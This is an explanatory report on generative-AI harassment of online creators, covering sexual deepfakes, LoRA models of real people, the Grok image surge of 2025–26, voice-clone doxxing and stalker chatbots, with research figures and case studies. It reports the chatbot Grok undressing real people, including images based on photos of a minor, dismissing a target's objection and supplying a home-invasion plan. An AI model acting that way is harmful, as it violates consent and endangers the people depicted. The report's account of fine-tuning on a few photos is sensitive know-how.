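# Harassment and copyright infringement of online creators and their fans with generative AI

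## What do harassment and copyright infringement by generative AI mean for a creator?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Since about 2022, these tools have been good and cheap enough for a stranger to imitate a particular person's face, voice or work, and people who publish online are easy to imitate. A streamer may find AI-generated sexual pictures of herself. A voice actor may hear an imitation of his voice reading insults he never recorded. An illustrator may find near-copies of her drawings in someone else's shop, and a musician's fans may send money to an account that imitates him. Some of this is copyright infringement, some is harassment, and some is neither, though the creator may feel the loss just as strongly.

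A creator is a person who publishes work or performances online for an audience, such as a streamer, illustrator, musician, voice actor or fan-fiction writer. A person can be a creator without having a large audience or doing the work full-time.

### Why creators publish what a generator needs

A creator's likeness (their recognisable face, body or voice) is often part of the product. Samermit, Turner and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 US creators for *Millions of people are watching you*. The creators distinguished themselves from traditional celebrities such as film actors. Their viewers expected frequent, authentic contact and could easily ask for it in comments and live chat, and the creators' income depended on providing it. One interviewee described a streamer friend who did not know how to say no to a viewer who had just given them $500, because that viewer's money was now paying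 the rent.

This kind of contact encourages parasocial relationships, in which followers feel they personally know a creator who does not know them. One interviewee said that people who had watched for a decade felt like they were friends or even family, while the creator had no idea who they were.

The job therefore leaves behind a large public archive: hours of a face in different lighting, long stretches of clear speech, years of finished drawings or songs. This archive reveals more than the creator intends. Samermit and colleagues recount how an attacker used a photograph of a kitchen to work out the address of a Minecraft player with 31 million subscribers, then posted the address. Publishing someone's private details to expose them to harm is called doxxing, and it doesn't require AI. With generative AI, people can also use the archive as raw material for imitations.

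### What the generators take in and put out

A generative model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) describes how training sets these weights. They start out random. Developers run the model on many examples, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights reflect patterns in the examples, and the model can apply those patterns to new requests.

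A text generator takes a written request, called a prompt, computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. The trained model can then turn pure noise and a caption into a new picture. The training sets are very large. The makers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, told the U.S. Copyright Office that they had used a filtered subset of two billion image and caption pairs.

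A voice clone is a model, or its output, that speaks or sings in a particular person's voice. Some current systems can read a script in someone's voice from a sample of their speech, with no extra training on that person. The *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes one of these systems, lists impersonation and non-consensual voice synthesis among the possible misuses. Video generators now produce picture and soundtrack together from a text description, and *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) reports a way to set the speaker's voice in the result with a short recording. In a test with 30 speakers, the method's output was closer to the real speaker than that of five dedicated voice-cloning systems on three automatic measures of voice similarity.

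A general image model may be unable to imitate an illustrator with 8,000 followers, but people can fine-tune it by training it further on a small set of examples, such as one artist's drawings or one person's photographs. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does this with less computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA uses *W* + *BA* in its place, where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables and only they change during training. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million values, while LoRA adjusts 64,000 if the shorter side of *B* and *A* is eight numbers. The add-on is a small file that people can share and attach to the larger model.

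*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that adapting an image model to one person takes as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer, which is within a hobbyist's reach. Many creators post 20 pictures in a month. The paper also stresses the difference between closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service, and open models, which anyone can download and modify. A closed service can filter its output, but someone running an open model on a private computer can leave the filter out.

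Image-to-image generation needs no training on the target. The user supplies an existing picture, with or without a text description, and the model produces a new image that keeps part of the old one, such as the pose, composition or face. An artist can use this to colour a sketch, but it can also be used to rework another person's drawing or for nudification, which means using AI to turn an ordinary picture of a real person into a sexual one. Nudified images are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery, which means real or synthetic sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

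*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, reports that this kind of abuse once required real intimate images, but publicly available photographs are now enough. The target may then have to prove that the picture is fake, and do so again as new versions appear. Many tools for making harmful synthetic content are free or cheap, require no expertise and allow anonymous use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

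A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video made or altered with AI that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) uses the word interchangeably with "digital replica" and notes that some replicas are welcome. For example, the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech has been limited since a stroke, used generative AI to release his first song in more than a decade. The technique was much the same as in an abusive voice clone, but Travis had chosen to use it.

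### The work, the likeness and the person's safety

People who discover a fake of themselves often say that someone has "stolen their content", which runs together three separate interests.

Copyright protects original works such as drawings, songs, texts, photographs and recordings, including recorded streams. It gives the owner exclusive rights, including the rights to copy and adapt the work. These rights have limits, such as fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without permission based on four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. Whether an AI output infringes depends on what it takes from a particular work.

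Copyright does not protect a person's identity, even when a protected work contains it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. "A voice is not copyrightable," a federal appeals court wrote in 1988, in the singer Bette Midler's case against Ford. A creator's copyright complaint about a deepfake therefore depends on who owns the source picture. If the deepfake starts from a selfie, the creator probably owns the copyright and can complain about the copying, but the copyright in a photograph that a fan took at a convention normally belongs to the fan.

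Most legal protection for a person's likeness comes from laws other than copyright. The right of publicity, found mainly in US state law, lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. Privacy law in most states also lets people sue over "false light", meaning publicity that knowingly or recklessly misrepresents them in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Intimate-image laws deal specifically with sexual pictures. According to *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), Denmark is the only country so far to have changed its copyright law to protect people against generative deepfakes.

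Personal safety is the third interest. Laws against threats, stalking and harassment address what the attacker did to the target, regardless of who owns the picture or whether there is one.

Suppose a streamer called Ines plays games on camera and sells prints of a fox she draws. A stranger makes a video in which Ines, with her own face and voice, stands in front of an exact copy of one of the prints, reads out her home address and invites viewers to visit. The video copies her work, fakes her likeness and puts her in danger. If the stranger had only run the print through an image generator and sold the slightly altered fox on shirts, the complaint would concern only copyright. An advertisement in Ines's cloned voice, with a new script and no copied recording, would concern her likeness. A hundred threatening emails written by a chatbot would concern only her safety.

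The stranger might also imitate Ines's style, generating a new fox that looks exactly like her work without reproducing any one drawing. Illustrators complain about this a great deal. US copyright law protects expression but not ideas, and courts have generally treated style as an idea. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel disputes how clean that line is and argues that some of what people call style is copyrightable some of the time. The U.S. Copyright Office took the artists' worry seriously. One artist told the Office that in November 2023 the top search result for an American artist's name was an AI imitation of that artist's style. The Office still recommended against including style in a new federal law on replicas, partly because later artists need to be free to build on earlier ones, and partly because rules against unfair competition and deceptive trade may already cover the worst cases.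 It left open the option of revisiting the question if they do not.

These distinctions matter when a creator tries to get something removed, because the removal tools are divided the same way. A takedown notice is a formal request that a platform remove material because it infringes copyright or another right, and the sender has to say which right. On YouTube, Content ID matches uploads against registered works and lets claimants block them or take their revenue. It can't detect a deepfake of Ines that contains none of her registered recordings. A separate system, likeness detection, looks for AI-made or AI-altered videos of people who have enrolled their face or singing voice.

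### Harassment before the tools spread

Creators faced plenty of harassment before generative AI. The best baseline is *It's common and a part of being a content creator* (Thomas et al., 2022), in which Google researchers surveyed 135 US creators between June and August 2021, the year before Stable Diffusion came out. The participants belonged to a programme for creators willing to take part in research, and 99% of them published on YouTube, usually alongside several other platforms. About a third earned more than half of their income from their content, and 44% had fewer than 10,000 followers on their largest platform.

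Almost all of the creators (95%) had experienced hate or harassment at least once in their careers, and about one in three faced it regularly. The detailed results give 30% for those who met at least one kind of attack "often" or "always", while the paper's introduction gives 36%. The researchers asked how often common attacks happened and whether rarer ones had ever happened.

| Kind of attack | Share of creators | Frequency |
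|---|---|---|
| Bullying, trolling, offensive comments | 66% | at least sometimes |
| Sexual harassment or unwanted sexual content | 35% | at least sometimes |
| Attacks on identity, hate speech | 31% | at least sometimes |
| Excessive negative ratings or reviews | 30% | at least sometimes |
| Threats of violence | 17% | at least sometimes |
| Rumours or conspiracy theories | 14% | at least sometimes |
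| Impersonation | 54% | at least once |
| Account hacked | 32% | at least once |
| Stalking or surveillance | 31% | at least once |
| False reports of abuse to a platform | 31% | at least once |
| Private chats, photos or information leaked | 26% | at least once |
| Faked or manipulated chats, photos or videos spread | 24% | at least once |

Two of these rows may include incidents that did not involve AI. More than half of the creators had already dealt with an impersonator, and about a quarter had seen faked or manipulated material about themselves in circulation. The survey had no question about how the fakes were made, and a doctored screenshot of a chat would have counted.

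The attacks also spread beyond the creator. Thomas and colleagues found that 20% of participants had experienced attacks that targeted other creators at the same time, 15% reported attacks on their audience, and 7% reported attacks on friends or family. An attacker hijacked and copied one participant's account, then asked the followers for money in the creator's name. Members of their own audience had attacked 42% of participants, and other creators had attacked 23%. Many participants dismissed the harassment, but 44% had left a platform at least temporarily because of it, and 19% had left one permanently.

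The sample behind these numbers is small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. It also includes only people who were still working as creators, so it misses anyone whom harassment had driven out, and probably the worst experiences too. The creators' results differ from those of the general public, 41% of whom reported online harassment in a Pew Research Center survey, partly because the creators were asked about a longer list of attacks. Creators with over a million followers had an estimated 15 times the odds of being impersonated of those with under 10,000, but the sample had so few very large accounts that the direction of this result is more believable than its size.

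Samermit and colleagues interviewed 23 creators between November 2021 and January 2022, and two-thirds had taken protective measures only after an attack or a bad scare. Those who were careful from the start usually wanted to keep their work secret, had already experienced harassment or discrimination, or had a friend or relative who knew about security.

The others had begun with small audiences and little idea of what could go wrong. They shared personal details because newcomers win viewers by being open, and they could not easily guess what would anger people. One interviewee got "brutal" comments over a salsa recipe. Caution cost another a good income from livestreams, which they gave up after a campaign of abuse because they could not control who turned up. By the time the danger was obvious, the creators' personal details were already public. About half of the interviewees deleted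 or edited what they had published, or paid for services that remove personal data, but could not remove all of it.

These interviews and the survey both come from Google and drew on creators in research programmes, so they are not fully independent of each other. The pattern is still plausible, and it is directly relevant to AI imitation. The precautions that the interviewees described mostly hide facts about a creator, such as a street name, a real name or the school a child attends. A careful streamer can avoid revealing all of these, but many could not also hide their face and voice without giving up the kind of show they make. For anyone who began years ago, recordings of both are already public.

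## How are sexual images of creators made and spread?

In 2017, making a sexual deepfake took technical skill and a large collection of pictures of the target. By 2025, a user of the social network X could make one from a single photograph by typing a sentence, and the result appeared publicly beneath the target's post. Throughout this period, most targets have been women.

### From face-swapping to a single photograph

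The first sexual deepfakes to draw wide attention were face-swaps. Face-swapping software learns a person's face from many pictures of it, then puts that face on the performer in an existing pornographic picture or video. This misuses the performer's body and work as well as the target's face. In December 2017, users of the forum site Reddit made dozens of fake nudes of famous women this way, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The early tools were hard to use and gave uneven results, so beginners joined groups where experienced members helped them. Reddit banned one such group, which had more than 90,000 subscribers, in February 2018. Many members moved to MrDeepFakes, a new website with a video library and a forum for technical help and commissions.

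By 2019, an app could automatically turn a picture of a clothed woman into a nude, so users needed no skill. Its developers had trained it only on images of women, and it could not produce images of men.

Fine-tuning came next, after Stable Diffusion's release in 2022. A face-swap can only reuse existing footage, but a LoRA file trained on about 20 photographs lets a model put the person in any scene, pose or outfit the user describes. Someone has to collect the photographs and run the training only once.

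Commercial nudification apps don't require users to train a model, and they need only one picture and a few minutes. Ding and colleagues cite a January 2026 count by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, that found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a picture. The apps had 705 million downloads, though that total counts downloads for any purpose. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

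Hobbyists now fine-tune open video models much as they fine-tuned image models, and they can also animate an edited still. According to The American Bazaar, the influencer Ashley St. Clair said that some of the fakes of her that appeared on X in January 2026 had been animated this way.

### Ready-made models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* gives the best count of the fine-tuned files. In the winter of 2024–25, Hawkins and colleagues collected data on every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models and the pictures made with them. In practice, the tag marked models of identifiable real people. They found 34,439 of these models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, and 80% were LoRA files. Uploads were still accelerating, with almost 2,400 new models in December 2024.

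To find out whom the models depicted, the researchers took a different sample of 15,349 reasonably popular variants of two open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face. They labelled each variant by hand from its name and description. They identified 2,083 as models of real people, and 2,008 of those (96%) depicted women. The often-quoted 96% describes only these 2,083 models, but in the larger first sample, 97 of the 100 most downloaded models also depicted women.

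Online creators are a minority in the data. Of the "Celebrity" models, 1,165 also had an Instagram tag, 504 a YouTube tag, 317 a Twitch tag and 287 a TikTok tag, though a model can have several of these tags. Thirteen of the top 100 models depicted internet personalities and accounted for about a tenth of the top 100's downloads. One target had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, so people did not have to be famous to be targeted.

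These figures count tools for depicting real people, not all of which were for sexual images. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and well under 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit labels. The site generally left a model up if its sample images were tame. What people generated at home is unknown. Hawkins and colleagues made no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and could not see models that circulated in private groups.

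A small number of enthusiasts uploaded a large share of the models. One user uploaded 975, while half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one.

People who could not train a model could pay someone else to do it. Civitai let users post paid requests, called bounties. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of them from October 2023 to January 2025. Sexual bounties paid about $6 on average and others paid $5.30, although some requesters seem to have paid extra outside the system. Using a language model and a human reviewer, the researchers identified 323 bounties that asked for a real person's likeness. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Actors were the largest group of targets, which also included influencers. Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly sexual, but most bounties on the site asked for LoRA files,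 which buyers can use to make pictures that the request never mentioned.

In four cases, the requester said the target was themselves or their spouse. One said so only after other users questioned the ethics of the request. Nobody could verify these claims, and the system gave the person in the pictures no way to confirm or refuse.

### The technologies around the image

A fake depends on other technologies besides the model that made it. Ding and colleagues identified eleven kinds of technology involved, drawing on more than a hundred sources, including academic studies, journalism and company policies. They grouped the technologies by role.

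| Part played | Technologies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative models; apps and websites that run them | Large general-purpose image datasets contain pornography, some of it non-consensual |
| Distribution | Channels for sharing images | Social networks and dedicated deepfake sites |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake-making communities; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | 34 nudification services had 24 million visitors in one month of 2023, helped by promotion on social media |
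| Infrastructure | Developer platforms; critical service providers, such as web hosts | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudification sites in one audit |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | Nudification apps are a business worth an estimated $36 million |

The map helps explain why removing one fake rarely ends the abuse. If a social network deletes a picture, the model that produced it still works, and a search engine may still lead people to another copy. The map also shows that ordinary companies have some control over the trade, because a nudification site needs hosting, visitors and a way to take payment. It does not measure how much each technology contributes. Ding and colleagues could not say which models the nudification apps use, because the apps do not disclose this and the researchers knew of no study that had traced the connection.

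### A closure and a ban in 2025

Two large parts of this system changed in May 2025, which gave researchers a chance to see what happens when a major supplier disappears.

MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, a law against non-consensual intimate imagery. According to a notice on the site, it closed because a "critical service provider" had ended its service, and nobody has confirmed a link with the law. The radio station KRPS reported in *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) that by November 2023 the site had hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, and viewers had watched them more than 1.5 billion times. The site's rules allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, but researchers found hundreds of cases involving private individuals.

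To see whether activity fell or moved elsewhere, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They named only 4chan, an anonymous message board, to avoid sending visitors to the others. On each forum they compared sections devoted to fakes with sections for other kinds of pornography. If *Y* is the number of weekly posts in a section for fakes, and *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on are the numbers in the other sections, the estimated effect is

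*Y* − (*w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂ + …)

The weights *w* are never negative and add up to one. The researchers chose them so that the blend in brackets matched *Y* as closely as possible before the law passed. This method, called a synthetic control, uses the blend to estimate what would have happened to the fakes section without the new law and the closure.

The fakes section of one unnamed site received on average 737 more posts a week than forecast, and 111 more newly active contributors. The AI section of the other unnamed site gained 103 posts a week, and 4chan's board for sexual requests gained about 3,300. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it had been the one affected. On the first site, the fakes section departed from its forecast more sharply than any of the other 26, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The 4chan board also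 departed most sharply, but with only ten sections to compare, that would happen by chance 10% of the time.

This is good evidence that fakes did not become scarcer on these forums, but weaker evidence that the closure or the law caused the increase. The first site's numbers began to climb in mid-March, about six weeks before either event and around the time of a deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act. 4chan had also been offline for eleven days in April. On the second site, the sections for "Fakes" and "Celebrities" showed no significant change. AI material might also have outgrown older kinds of pornography in those months because the tools were improving. MrDeepFakes was also less central than its reputation suggested. Researchers had counted 1,880 contributors there, while the fakes section of the first unnamed site had 12,151.

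Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. It extended the ban to the whole platform in May 2025 (Ding and colleagues date the new terms to April). About 5,000 of the models of real people then reappeared on Hugging Face, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban probably made such models harder to find in public. It could not remove copies that people had already downloaded, and nobody has measured whether it reduced the number of fakes.

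### Grok, winter 2025–26

Within months, people could get much the same result without finding a model. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on X, which xAI also owns. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs that other people had posted. Grok removed clothes, put people in bikinis or moved them into sexually suggestive positions, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk ex Ashley St. Clair says she's considering legal action* (2026). It then posted the altered picture as a public reply, so a single request both made the fake and published it where the target's followers were likely to see it.

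St. Clair learned of the first picture from a friend. The American Bazaar reported that she told Grok she had not consented and asked it to take the picture down, and that Grok replied that the post was "humorous". Grok later promised to make no more images of her. Users kept requesting them, the images became more explicit, and some were based on photographs of her at 14.

Requests to Grok surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture it had generated of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the following nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The women pictured included popular influencers, musicians and actresses, as well as everyday users of X.

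The widely quoted figure of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. With the help of AI, it sorted a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which corresponds to about 3 million of the full 4.6 million. With a sample this large, the random error is less than one percentage point.

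The Center's count depends more on how it defined a sexualised image than on how it sampled. It included any picture that showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A picture of someone in a bikini counted, whether or not the person had consented. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. With so few pictures, random error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

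Other counts support the general picture. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of Grok's posts, checked a selection by hand, and reached a conservative estimate of 41%, or 1.8 million images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed a separate set of more than 20,000 images, found people in minimal clothing in 53%, and classed 81% of those people as women. This suggests that about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing, which is close to the Times's 41%. Even 1.8 million images is far more than the 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes, although a bikini picture and a pornographic video are hardly equivalent.

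On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Ding and colleagues note that non-paying users could still reach the same model through Grok's website, its mobile app and other parts of X. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers, the German broadcaster DW reported. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The standalone app reportedly continued to undress people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The new limits therefore applied mainly to public pictures, and people could still make fakes in private and post them elsewhere.

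### Three cases

In January 2023 a streamer known as Atrioc accidentally showed his live audience a browser tab open on a website that sold access to sexual deepfakes of women who stream on Twitch, some of whom he knew. The page showed Imane Anys, who streams as Pokimane. She said little at the time because she felt "publicly humiliated". Atrioc admitted visiting the site and apologised, and there is no evidence that he made any of the images.

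Pokimane discussed the deepfake scandal involving Atrioc in October 2026, as reported in Tech Times UK's *Twitch Star Pokimane Says AI Deepfake Scandal Involving Atrioc Still Triggers 'Fight-or-Flight'* (2026). Nearly four years after the scandal, she said, seeing Atrioc's name or face still made her anxious and told her brain, "You are not safe here." Atrioc had offered $3,000 towards removing the material. She said she had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on removal, which few creators could afford. Tech Times UK does not report how much of the material this removed. She also said she was not asking anyone to exclude Atrioc, who withdrew from a planned panel at TwitchCon, a convention for streamers and fans.

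In 2024, around the release of a film she had acted in, the actor and artist Joanne Chew searched for her own name and found face-swapped pornography of herself. Someone was posting it to popular sites with her full name in the titles, next to racist slurs. Friends with bigger followings told her that this happened as a career progressed, so she tried to ignore it. When she looked again around August, there was far more, and one album eventually held over 2,000 items. 404 Media's *I Want to Make You Immortal* describes how a man calling himself Ron seemed to be behind nearly all of it. He also messaged her on Instagram and Facebook, alternating between insults, apologies and declarations of devotion, and uploaded another video on the same day that he begged her forgiveness.

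Chew reported his YouTube channel, but YouTube replied that it could not identify a violation of its privacy guidelines, which cover AI-made content that looks like the person complaining. He took the videos down later that month, after she had described the harassment publicly, but new accounts were posting them again by November. Other people also reposted the files, so the abuse could continue without him. She did not go to the police, because she had had bad experiences when reporting an assault. Charles DeBarber, an online investigator, got much of the material removed by reporting it and sending takedown notices, and a Google search for her name stopped returning pornographic sites. Some of the material is still online, and Chew, who does corporate work between acting jobs, worries about what a background check might find.

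404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* describes messages that Kylie Brewer, who makes videos about feminist history, received in the first week of January 2026. Strangers asked whether she had opened an account on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, and a friend warned her that pictures were going around. Someone had used Grok to make sexual images of her and was charging subscribers to see them on a page in her name. One picture seemed to be based on a swimsuit photograph from her Instagram, and another showed her in a pose that matched no photograph she had shared.

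OnlyFans forbids impersonation and deepfakes, and the fake account was already gone when Brewer opened one of the links, according to Complex's *Influencer Says AI Deepfakes Were Used to Make Fake OnlyFans Account*. The article does not say who reported the account. The quick removal gave Brewer little comfort because, she said, even if she tracked the person down, someone else could do the same with different pictures.

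### When viewers know the image is fake

A sexual deepfake can do damage even when people know it is fake. Some people are fooled, like the strangers who asked Brewer whether the account was hers. But her friend had noticed that the pictures did not look real, and the customers of the website in Atrioc's broadcast were paying for deepfakes and presumably knew it. Brewer said people assume that unreal pictures do less damage, but that fake pictures were worse for her, because they left her with no sense of control and a fear that "they could do this to anyone".

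Arora, Miranda Mora and Zarzycka (2026), in *Deepfake Abuse and Gendered Digital Creative Violence*, make a similar argument from research in Mexico. In 2025 they interviewed six survivors of image-based abuse and six lawyers, activists and academics. In their view, the violation begins when someone makes the image, and sharing it or threatening to share it makes the harm worse. Even if an "AI-generated" label corrected a false belief about what the woman did, someone would still have turned her into sexual material without asking her.

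When a real intimate photograph leaks, relatives and officials often ask the woman why she took it. That question applies less to a fake, and the paper suggests that this can reduce self-blame and make people more willing to report the abuse. Survivors of fakes are still sometimes blamed, however. One survivor said that the public prosecutor's office advised her to post pictures of her face but not of her body, which would not prevent a face-swap.

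The survivors also described withdrawing from public life. One stayed off social media for a year except to post about her case. Another checked who had viewed each upload and blocked anyone she did not recognise, about 200 profiles. A creator who did either would lose part of her audience and perhaps her income.

The study provides limited evidence about deepfakes, because only two of the six survivors had faced AI-made images and most quotations do not show which kind of abuse the speaker had experienced. Google funded the fieldwork and employs one of the three researchers. Still, these women described losing trust in people, including friends and partners, and Pokimane said something similar about her own circle. After Atrioc attended the wedding of two mutual friends, Pokimane wondered about the people close to her: "Do they agree with me or do they not?"

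## How are cloned voices, faces and chatbots used to threaten or discredit creators?

Harassers also make non-sexual fakes. They can clone a voice actor's voice to read out her home address, or make a realistic video of a campaigner being murdered. Few cases are well documented, and some of the targets were not creators, but the same methods work against creators.

### Giving away an address

In February 2023, anonymous accounts on Twitter (now X) posted audio clips in which imitations of voice actors read out the actors' home addresses, mixed with racist and homophobic abuse. Vice's *Video Game Voice Actors Doxed and Harassed in Targeted AI Voice Attack* draws on interviews with four targets who had all worked on video games. In one clip, the imitated voice gave the actor's name as the speaker's, as if she were publishing her own address and the abuse were her opinion.

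Voice actor Tom Schalk learned he was being harassed when someone tagged him in a post, where he first noticed his address. He and another target, Zane Schacht, had publicly criticised generative AI, according to Gizmodo's *Voice Actors Say AI Is Being Used to Fuel a Nightmarish Harassment*. Schalk thought the harassers wanted to provoke actors who had criticised the technology.

Neither Vice nor Gizmodo explains how the harassers got the addresses, which a voice model could not have supplied. The voices were much easier to get, because working voice actors can be heard in games, videos and the samples on their own websites, and they can't withdraw most of these recordings. Cloning a voice once took hours of recordings but now takes less than a minute, according to *AI is making death threats way more realistic*, a 2025 New York Times report reprinted in The Star.

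Voice actors also hand over recordings that the public never hears. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors with four to 20 years' experience for *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*. The actors described sending auditions to clients they could not always identify. Several suspected that someone had misused their auditions, but they had no way to track a file once they sent it.

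The cloned voices in the Twitter attack were not especially good. Schalk told Gizmodo that his "didn't exactly sound like me". But the address was real, so a listener who recognised the voice as fake could still go to his home. Schalk said Twitter's support system had found nothing wrong with the post or the account. By the time Vice published its article, Twitter had removed one of the tweets and suspended one account.

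Some of the posts credited the clips to ElevenLabs, a company that sells voice-generation software. ElevenLabs told the targets that it could trace every request and that the clips with the addresses had not come from its system. It admitted that its software had produced another clip the accounts shared, an imitation of a video game character. Later reports that name ElevenLabs as the source omit its denial, which rests on the company's own records.

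A chatbot can also reveal a target's address and make it seem that the target wants visitors. In the clearest case, the target was a professor in Massachusetts, not a creator. James Florence Jr., who had stalked her for years, admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025) that he used her name, picture and personal information to make at least three chatbots on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024.

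On platforms of this kind, a user describes a character and other people chat with it. The description guides the language model's replies, so any private fact in it can come up in conversation. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform to Dox and Harass* quotes a court filing that lists what Florence put in the description, including the professor's date of birth, address, job, hobbies and usual clothes, her husband's name and the date of her mother's death. If someone asked the chatbot where she lived, it could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

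Florence had similarly targeted another woman without a chatbot, writing a false profile that described her supposed sexual preferences, gave her home address and invited strangers to contact her. Unlike a profile, a chatbot can answer questions at any hour without its maker present. Strangers sent the professor dozens of distressing messages and calls. The statement of facts connects these with the pictures and details Florence had posted, so it is unclear whether the chatbots led anyone to contact her.

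Florence pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison that July, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025). Much of what he gave the chatbots, such as hobbies, education and typical dress, is information many creators routinely share with viewers.

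### Picturing a murder

In 2025, Caitlin Roper and her colleagues at Collective Shout, an Australian activist group, campaigned against video games that glorify rape, incest and sexual torture. In response, Roper received hundreds of harassing posts, mostly on X. Some contained AI-generated pictures and videos of her violent death.

In some of the videos she was wearing a blue floral dress that she owns. "It's these weird little details that make it feel more real," she said, calling this a different kind of violation. A threat that includes the target's own clothes, unlike a generic one, suggests that its maker has studied her and perhaps been near her, and she can't tell at a glance whether that is true.

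The dress probably came from a photograph of Roper wearing it that an Australian newspaper had published a few years earlier. An image generator working from that photograph could easily have kept the clothes along with the face, and the person who made the video may not have noticed the dress. Creators have published thousands of such details, including their bedrooms, pets and favourite mugs, and any of them could appear in a fake in the same way.

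Some of the harassers also claimed to have used the chatbot Grok to find out how to reach the women at home and at local cafes. This boast may not have been true, but it would frighten someone who had just seen a faked video of her own death. In July 2025 a lawyer in Minneapolis said that Grok had given an anonymous user detailed instructions for breaking into his house and attacking him. The chatbot supplied the content of that threat, which required no imitation of the lawyer.

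X took down some of the posts and accounts that targeted Roper, but repeatedly told her that other posts showing her violent death did not break its rules. It also once recommended that she follow one of her harassers. When she published some examples, X temporarily locked her account for gratuitous gore. Neither X nor xAI responded to the New York Times.

### Inventing words and behaviour

Some fakes are aimed at the target's audience or clients. They make the target appear to say or do something shameful, and the harm depends on what other people believe or repeat.

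*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) collected examples of voice misuse from public databases of AI incidents, more than 2,000 Reddit posts and comments, and an online form where people could report experienced or suspected misuse. The 187 people who used the form, all in the United States, included 96 voice actors, 71 members of the general public and 20 better-known people, such as podcasters, YouTubers and political figures. Two researchers sorted the material into 82 kinds of risk. The researchers say the resulting catalogue doesn't measure how common or severe the risks are.

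One entry concerns Erica Lindbeck, who voiced a character in the video game *Persona 5*. An AI-generated video imitated the character's voice singing lyrics Lindbeck had not agreed to perform. The video was removed on request, but the incident set off online harassment and she deleted her Twitter account. The harassment, which did not require AI, seems to have harmed her more than the song did. In another entry, several YouTube channels allegedly used the face and voice of a prominent Indian journalist to present invented news reports under his name.

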